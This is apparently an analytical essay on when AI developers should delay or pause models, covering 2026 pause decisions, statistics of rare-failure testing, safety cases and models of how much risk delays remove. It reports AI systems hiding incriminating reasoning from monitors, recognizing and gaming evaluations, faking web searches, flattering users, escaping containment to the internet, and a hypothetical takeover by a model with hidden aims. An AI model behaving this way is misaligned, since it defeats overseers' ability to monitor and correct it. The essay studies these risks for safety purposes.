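The decision is closest to weak precaution, because Anthropic accepted a limited loss without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic paused before the model existed, whereas Bostrom advises pausing once the system is finished. Pausing that early makes sense if the main worry is theft or a loss of control during training, since there are no weights to steal yet. It makes less sense if the hardest safety problems will appear only in the finished model, because Anthropic may then need to pause again.

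### What prompted each decision

| Decision | Prompted by | What the company held back | For how long | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Written threshold that Anthropic could not rule out | Answers to some weapons-related requests | No announced delay | Rule-out standard |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Discretion | Public access | No end date | Option value |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Incident | Reinforcement learning and other research | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Option value |
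| Astra | Written threshold, at first not ruled out and later confirmed | Parts of development; release; then the most advanced hacking abilities | 27 days from warning to release | Strong precaution with an unstated limit |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | Training of its most advanced models | About six days | Strong precaution with an unstated limit |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretion, after bad test results | Release | Never released; replacement after 50 days | Option value |
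| Anthropic's next model | Discretion | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Weak precaution |

Only the Opus 4 and Astra decisions were prompted by written thresholds. In both cases the company acted while it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, which is when a safety buffer is most useful. OpenAI's training pauses came after its models had already gone beyond their limits.

The discretionary decisions covered dangers that the written thresholds handled poorly. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, so a model that becomes less honest without becoming more capable may not cross one. But outsiders cannot predict discretionary decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out from Jain's remark how much deception would have been acceptable, or could hold the company to the same standard next time.

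### Evidence that caution works

On a favorable reading, these cases show that developers can exercise restraint despite competition. OpenAI withheld a flagship model a day before its annual conference for software developers, and said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays". Anthropic slowed its next model 11 days after its stock market debut. Investors did not initially punish the company, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

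The delays also turned up faults that the companies could fix, such as the flaws OpenAI's agents found in September. OpenAI's test results for Astra also suggest that such faults can be fixed. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior.

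These figures compare Astra with an older model, so they do not measure the effect of the delay. Some of the improvement came from changes to the pretraining data, which OpenAI must have made before it slowed Astra down in August. To isolate the effect of the delay, OpenAI would have to publish results for Astra as it was on August 7 and on September 3.

### Evidence that the delays were too short or too lenient

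Critics can point out that the companies set their own standards, ran most of the tests and decided when they had passed. A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

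OpenAI's second pause is evidence that its first did not solve the problem. On August 18 the company described new controls to keep risky research off the internet, but the research model gained limited internet access the following month. This suggests that OpenAI resumed some training before its containment was reliable. It does not prove that the controls were useless, because OpenAI had only begun to introduce some of them. By late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents.

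Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules on its own, and thought it was less inclined to. But if a model can hide its reasoning, few flags from the monitors are weaker evidence of good behavior.

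The lack of a catastrophe after these releases is only weak evidence that delays work. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that delays cut each release's risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.4%, as in the worked example, or that they have no effect. After five delayed releases without a catastrophe, that person should be only 52% confident that delays work, because five releases would probably have gone well anyway. Evidence about what the developers found and fixed is much more informative. GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case for delay, because OpenAI saw a specific problem and changed its decision. The September pause is a weaker case, because nobody outside the company had confirmed the repairs.

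### Employees' doubts

People inside the companies can see evidence that outsiders cannot. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, NPR reported. Some employees wanted more than a delay to one model. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios.

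By November, several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI. Nolan reported that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters.

A few people who chose to speak publicly cannot show how common such doubts are among their colleagues. Their views still carry some weight, because employees know the systems well and many have a financial interest in releasing them. If the greatest danger is AI that builds better AI, delaying only the release would do little to reduce it, because the companies' own staff could keep using the models for research.

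## How much testing can show about a rare disaster

OpenAI ended its 2026 delays after deciding, based partly on its own tests, that its safeguards were good enough. Disagreements about such decisions often begin with how much the tests can show. A developer that calls its system "probably safe" needs at least a rough idea of how probable a disaster is, but the worst disasters may be too rare for any test to reveal.

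### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs *n* test conversations and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model really fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as plausible unless it would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one at which

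(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, a developer needs about 30,000 test conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 conversations.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion conversations |
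|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure may not be low enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that it can still produce many failures if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

The 2% in the worked example is the chance that the system is dangerous at all, while the failure rate is how often a dangerous system misbehaves. If a dangerous system misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations, the developer needs about 16,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of catching it. If it misbehaves once in a million, the same test has less than a 2% chance of catching it. So a developer cannot know what share of dangerous systems its test catches without some idea of how often they would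 misbehave.

### Why more testing is not enough

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that testing alone could not show that a complex program met the airliner standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and an observer had no prior opinion about its reliability. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then

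*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one-half, so a program has even odds of running another billion hours without failure only after a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. An AI developer can run many copies at once, and a million copies would complete those hours in six weeks. But the developer would have to give every copy realistic work and notice every failure.

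An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. One possible reason for the trust is past success. If a company's methods have succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knew beforehand how good they were, the chance that they will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer whose last 12 systems caused no disaster, that is 13/14, which leaves a 7% chance of failure. The developer may have good reasons to expect a lower chance, but the formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which were weaker.

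Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because the most common faults appear first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the new fault may be worse than the old one.

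All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. The same operating system can be reliable in one office and unreliable in another because people use it differently. The problem is worse for AI models because users keep finding new uses for them, and attackers look for the requests most likely to cause harm. Thirty thousand harmless conversations with ordinary customers are therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

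One solution is to avoid depending on a single program. British nuclear guidelines told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection therefore had to have separate safety systems. An AI developer can similarly use monitoring and containment that still work if the model misbehaves.

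### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but answer it once in many thousands of attempts. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will answer, either by repeating the request or by calculating from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then use the ten requests with the highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

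For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of a set of 1,000 requests each get a harmful answer at least once in a million attempts, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 10,000. The number of zeros in these odds has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the method assumes it will fall by another third each time the set becomes ten times larger. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

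Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for so small a test, but an error of that size could change the developer's decision. In the worked example, the estimated risk is 2%, so a forecast within a factor of ten would allow a true risk anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The developer should release the system immediately if the risk is 0.2% and abandon it if the risk is 20%. The researchers tested the method only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, and they did not study attackers who change their requests after seeing what works.

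Other researchers make failures more common so that they are easier to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of a model, collecting its harmful answers and calculating how likely the original model is to give the same answers. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. But if the unsafe version rarely fails in the ways that the original does, the estimate can be badly wrong.

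OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared in the replies, then compared those rates with the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its estimates of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five.

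The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The researchers blame this error mostly on differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix. They also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. The chance that it would include even one such case is about 10%.

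### Models that recognize tests

A test can mislead even when it includes the right situations, because a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

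OpenAI's conventional tests were even easier to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it identified 98.9% to 100% of them as tests, depending on the type, but mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Many of the tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Models don't always consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test.

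Recognizing a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. But it also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, so such a difference is possible. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. The evaluator could not tell whether good behavior in the test meant good behavior elsewhere.

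Suppose that half of the dangerous systems the test would have caught in the worked example recognize the test and pass. The test then catches 40% of dangerous systems instead of 80%. Waiting is worth about 64 points instead of 80, so its advantage over immediate release falls from 22 points to 6. If the test catches less than about 24% of dangerous systems, the developer should release the system now.

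In this example, a worse test leads to an earlier release only because the developer still puts the risk at 2%, which is below the break-even probability. If it put the risk at 6%, it should withhold the system if it had no good test.

A developer that doesn't know its test has become weaker will still think that a system that passes has a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. But of 10,000 systems like this one, 9,310 safe ones and 120 dangerous ones would now pass, so the actual chance is about 1.3%. If the developer has promised not to release anything with a risk above 1%, it will unknowingly break that promise by releasing the system.

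Simulated conversations can reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test in simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, on each of three measures. But these conversations seldom include the extreme situations where a model might do the most damage, and the artificial tests that do include them are easier to recognize. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test, and a good result on one cannot make up for a poor result on the other.

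### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When testing cannot rule out a disaster, experts may offer a theoretical argument that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument itself is sound. The full probability is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

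Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the analysis's estimate and makes up almost all of the total risk.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right.

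When an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high, because almost any other answer is higher. A mistake in an ordinary estimate could just as easily make it too high or too low. Some might object that worrying about mistaken safety arguments would rule out every action, since even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe is not infallible. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

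The correction is much smaller for a risk like the 2% in the worked example. If the estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the overall risk rises only to 2.1%, even if disaster is certain when the estimate is flawed. But an estimate for a new kind of AI system may be far less reliable. If it has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, and the true risk is 20% when it is flawed, the overall risk is 5.6%. That is above the break-even probability of 4.8%, so the developer should no longer release the system without testing it.

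### Particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem with machines that smash particles together at very high energies. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, might create *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its main evidence was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

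The analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to measure.

The safety argument for the collider contained a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody could have known that until the flaw was found.

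Safety reviewers for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that it would not create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Most theories implied that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that argument failed too, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to be wrong, so the review was stronger than one long chain of reasoning.

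Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis before the collider started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had justified a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. Nobody can be that certain that an argument is correct, even if the argument implies such a number.

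### The Trinity test and "three in a million"

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion and set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the American bomb project, calculated that this was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Other physicists then studied the problem in more detail and found that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, in the Trinity test.

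Bethe rejected the popular story that the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million and went ahead anyway. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the number to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. When a professor named Horace Dudley repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible", and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan's retelling changes the number to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

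The story is therefore poor evidence that scientists knowingly accepted a measured risk of ending the world. A 1946 technical report by three of the project's physicists compares energy gains with energy losses and gives no probability of disaster.

Bethe's claim that ignition was "impossible" still depended on the physics being right. Soon after the war, he had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The 1946 report ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1954, the Castle Bravo bomb test produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The bomb's designers understood the basic physics well, but their model left out an important reaction involving one form of lithium.

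### What safety cases add

A safety case lets other people look for mistakes like these before they matter. Its writers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. For the system in the worked example, they might argue that it cannot help anyone make a weapon, that its safeguards would stop it if it could, and that staff would notice and respond if the safeguards failed. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems now use them too.

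A safety case has to explain why a system's test scores mean that it is safe, whereas readers of a list of scores have to work that out themselves. If a developer argues that its model is harmless because it behaved well in a test, a reviewer can ask whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognizable the test is.

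Several arguments are better than one only if they don't share a weakness. If two arguments each have a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if both rely on the same test, they could both be wrong because the model recognized it was being tested, and the chance that both are flawed could be as high as 10%. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the teams.

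Critics also worry about what a safety case may leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases and draws on older industries, where engineers assess their confidence in the safety argument and update the argument throughout a system's life. If a developer writes a safety case only once, just before release, it will not cover the uses and attacks that people invent later. The people writing it may also overlook problems because they want the system to pass. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work. Even then, no argument can fully account for the chance that it is mistaken.

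Anyone who has to decide whether to delay an AI system must use rough expert estimates of the probability of disaster, because doing nothing is also a choice. Some people think developers should ignore these estimates because they are guesswork, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either.

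The larger the possible loss, the more reliable the estimate must be. Suppose the risk from the system in the worked example is negligible if the safety case's argument is sound, but 2% if the argument is flawed. With a loss of 2,000 points, the developer could release the system even if the argument were flawed, because 2% is below the break-even probability. With a loss of 2,000,000 points, which counts future generations, the developer would have to be at least 99.75% sure that the argument was sound. By the formula for past successes, that would take about 400 earlier arguments of the same kind, all correct.

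## How much safety a delay buys

When testing leaves too much doubt, a developer can delay a system and use the time to study it or make it safer. Many people who want AI companies to slow down agree on this but disagree about whether the companies need weeks, a year or two, or much longer.

### The case for one or two extra years

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the open letter called for one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show faults such as deception, so researchers can now study them. He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

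The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, thinks this is far too little. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. The group has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

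The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. This dispute is about much more capable models, so a good record with current ones would not settle it.

### Waiting periods between models

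In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

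In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The delay is small because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 10% faster, 60 days of work with the old model would have taken about 55 days with the new one, so researchers lose about five days. If it would double their speed, they lose 30. These losses add up over successive models.

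Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even these delays depend on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

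Häggström compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the 14-day commitment, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

All these estimates depend on how quickly AI learns to do research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value. In the model, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 with the slower improvement, compared with June 2027 with the faster improvement.

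A company could gain more time by limiting its research on new capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping this research at 15% of the company's computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests that a cap and a waiting period can work together, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more of its effect later.

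Besides delaying development, a waiting period gives staff time to test a model before it influences its successor. A 14-day wait with good tests could therefore be worth more than the 37 days of delay alone, but without extra tests it provides only the delay.

### Turning time into protection

The economist Li Gan has modeled how much protection a given delay provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its *hazard* is the chance per month that it happens, if it has not happened already:

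(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given ability in operation. The *step hazard*, *k*, is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, and *v* is the speed of advance. Safety knowledge, *s*, reduces both kinds of danger, and adding about 0.69 to it halves them. Gan compares these hazards to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where each day at altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of the climb. A slower party faces the same climb but spends more days on the mountain, so going slowly is safer only if the climbers learn something on the way.

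Gan's scenario uses judgments from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all mental work, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Each month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

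Gan's formula gives the following risks if the company pauses at the start, keeps its usual share of safety research and then continues as it would have done. The 37 and 126 days are Gould and Bostock's estimates. They are treated here as full pauses, which overstates how much waiting periods reduce risk, because capability research continues during them.

| Length of pause | Safety research achieves nothing | It removes about 4% of later hazard a month | It removes 8.3% a month |
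|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 37 days | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| 126 days | 75% | 69% | 62% |
| 1 year | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 years | 76% | 41% | 18% |

Amodei's one or two years of delay greatly reduce the risk if safety research is productive, but the remaining risk is still far higher than the AI Futures Project would accept. The delay doesn't reduce the risk at all if the research is unproductive.

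Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan derived the 8.3% from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of outside risk assessment would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and from an assumption that such a system would act like a one-year pause. The model is therefore not evidence that a one-year delay would reduce the risk that much. The 75% is also disputed. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a hostile AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%.

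The model is more useful for checking whether a government can keep two promises, to limit the monthly risk and to limit the delay. In the scenario, the last AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, 20 times the usual amount, it would produce safety knowledge less than three times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17. If development may take at most 12 months longer than the original 18, no plan can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

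Gan finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69%. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original path of development. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs an eighth of its computers for development, instead of half, and uses the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%.

A company can also gain some safety without any delay by taking computing power from its customers instead of from capability research. In the same scenario, Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this cuts the risk from 75% to 51% and leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

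### Pausing early or late

Bostrom advises pausing once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can learn more from it than from its predecessors. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar case and adds that governments often act only after they have seen what a technology does. In Gan's model, the value of a short extra pause, per month, is

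*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* the total hazard still ahead and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the 18 months, *A* is large and *w* is tiny, so a one-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 72%. By month 16, little of the hazard is still ahead and the current model is already dangerous, so a pause does more harm than good.

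A late pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and if early findings stop applying to later models. Gan tests both conditions with a 12-month pause. During the pause, the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, which more than doubles the usual rate of learning.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
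|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for stronger models helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and then by three percentage points. The gain could be larger if researchers learned far more from the finished system than this, as Bostrom expects. But a company that plans a late pause has to recognize the right moment. In Gan's scenario, hazard rises so steeply at the end that staying at the final level for one month would carry about a 70% risk of catastrophe. Starting the pause a few months late would do much more harm than starting it equally early.

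### Learning from public use

Some people think developers learn about safety mainly from releasing their systems. OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, which means releasing each model while it is only somewhat more capable than the last, learning from how people use and misuse it, and giving society time to adjust. On this view, a company that delays a model for a year of laboratory work may learn less about safety than one that releases it and monitors its use.

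Public use has revealed faults that tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a small trial with users. OpenAI's simulation also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would pretend to have searched for something.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that a company should not delay release unless it also slows development and internal use. If it delays only the release, its own staff have much stronger models than everyone else. The public and the government then don't see what AI can do, outside researchers can't study the strongest models, and power becomes concentrated among a few people. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training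 it. It concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release may help other developers speed up their research.

Staged access is meant to provide some of this knowledge at less risk. The essay's guess is that a release to selected partners misses most of the benefits, because it doesn't show the public what AI can do. A small trial of the flattering ChatGPT update did not reveal the problem, which supports part of this objection. But a small group can be enough when the developer knows what to look for. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio alone found that one of the system's safeguard layers was weak. Staged access is therefore better for answering a specific question than for finding unexpected problems.

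The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start Amodei's 60-day waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Releasing a model is risky, but he thinks using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it to build the next one. Releasing first makes sense if the main danger is a loss of control. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, release may be the greater risk, and staff could instead test it privately during the waiting period.

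### Harm that gives no second chance

A company can learn from a disaster only if people survive it and still control the technology. It could withdraw the flattering update and train a better one, but it couldn't do that after an AI takeover. Using weaker models can still give earlier warnings, as the Hugging Face incident did, if they show the same faults as stronger models while the damage is small. But a sufficiently capable model might behave well until it was able to take over.

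*Beware delaying public deployment* uses the scenario *AI 2027* to argue that the decisive mistake comes before release. In the scenario, a model that secretly has its own aims takes over AI research inside a company and builds a successor that shares them. By the time anyone debates releasing the successor, the company's leaders and the government already defer to it. A company that follows this reasoning would be most careful before letting a model do AI research unsupervised. Months of public use of earlier models could inform that decision, but the company would still have to make it.

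### What a delay costs

The most obvious harm of a delay is that people go without the system's benefits. In Gan's plan with a year of safety research, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another plan needs only seven and a half months at the start and reduces the loss to 4.1%. These figures don't count people who die waiting for a cure. The loss may be smaller than it seems because, according to an interview summary by Tom Reed, most companies have barely begun to use current models and could spend years getting more out of them even if nobody trained a new one.

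During a delay, people also remain exposed to existing systems. This matters most when safety research is going badly. Gan finds that if this research achieves nothing, making researchers use models from 21 months earlier raises the risk of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points, because it prolongs the period when the most capable models are running. That lag is far longer than the waits Amodei proposes, but it shows that slowing down can backfire in that case.

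A delay can also create an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips or research that allows a sudden jump in capabilities once the delay ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting companies keep training during a waiting period to avoid this. If they had to stop, their researchers would still find better methods, and the next model would be a bigger step. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has this drawback, because its next model can use whatever its researchers discover in that time.

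Whether catching up after a pause is dangerous depends on what makes AI dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company returns with more computers and gets through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The scenario assumes that big, fast steps are no more dangerous than the same progress in small ones. If they are more dangerous, the early pause could raise the risk too. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that investing more to get powerful AI sooner would probably make the eventual takeoff faster, so rushing is not a reliable way to avoid a sudden jump either.

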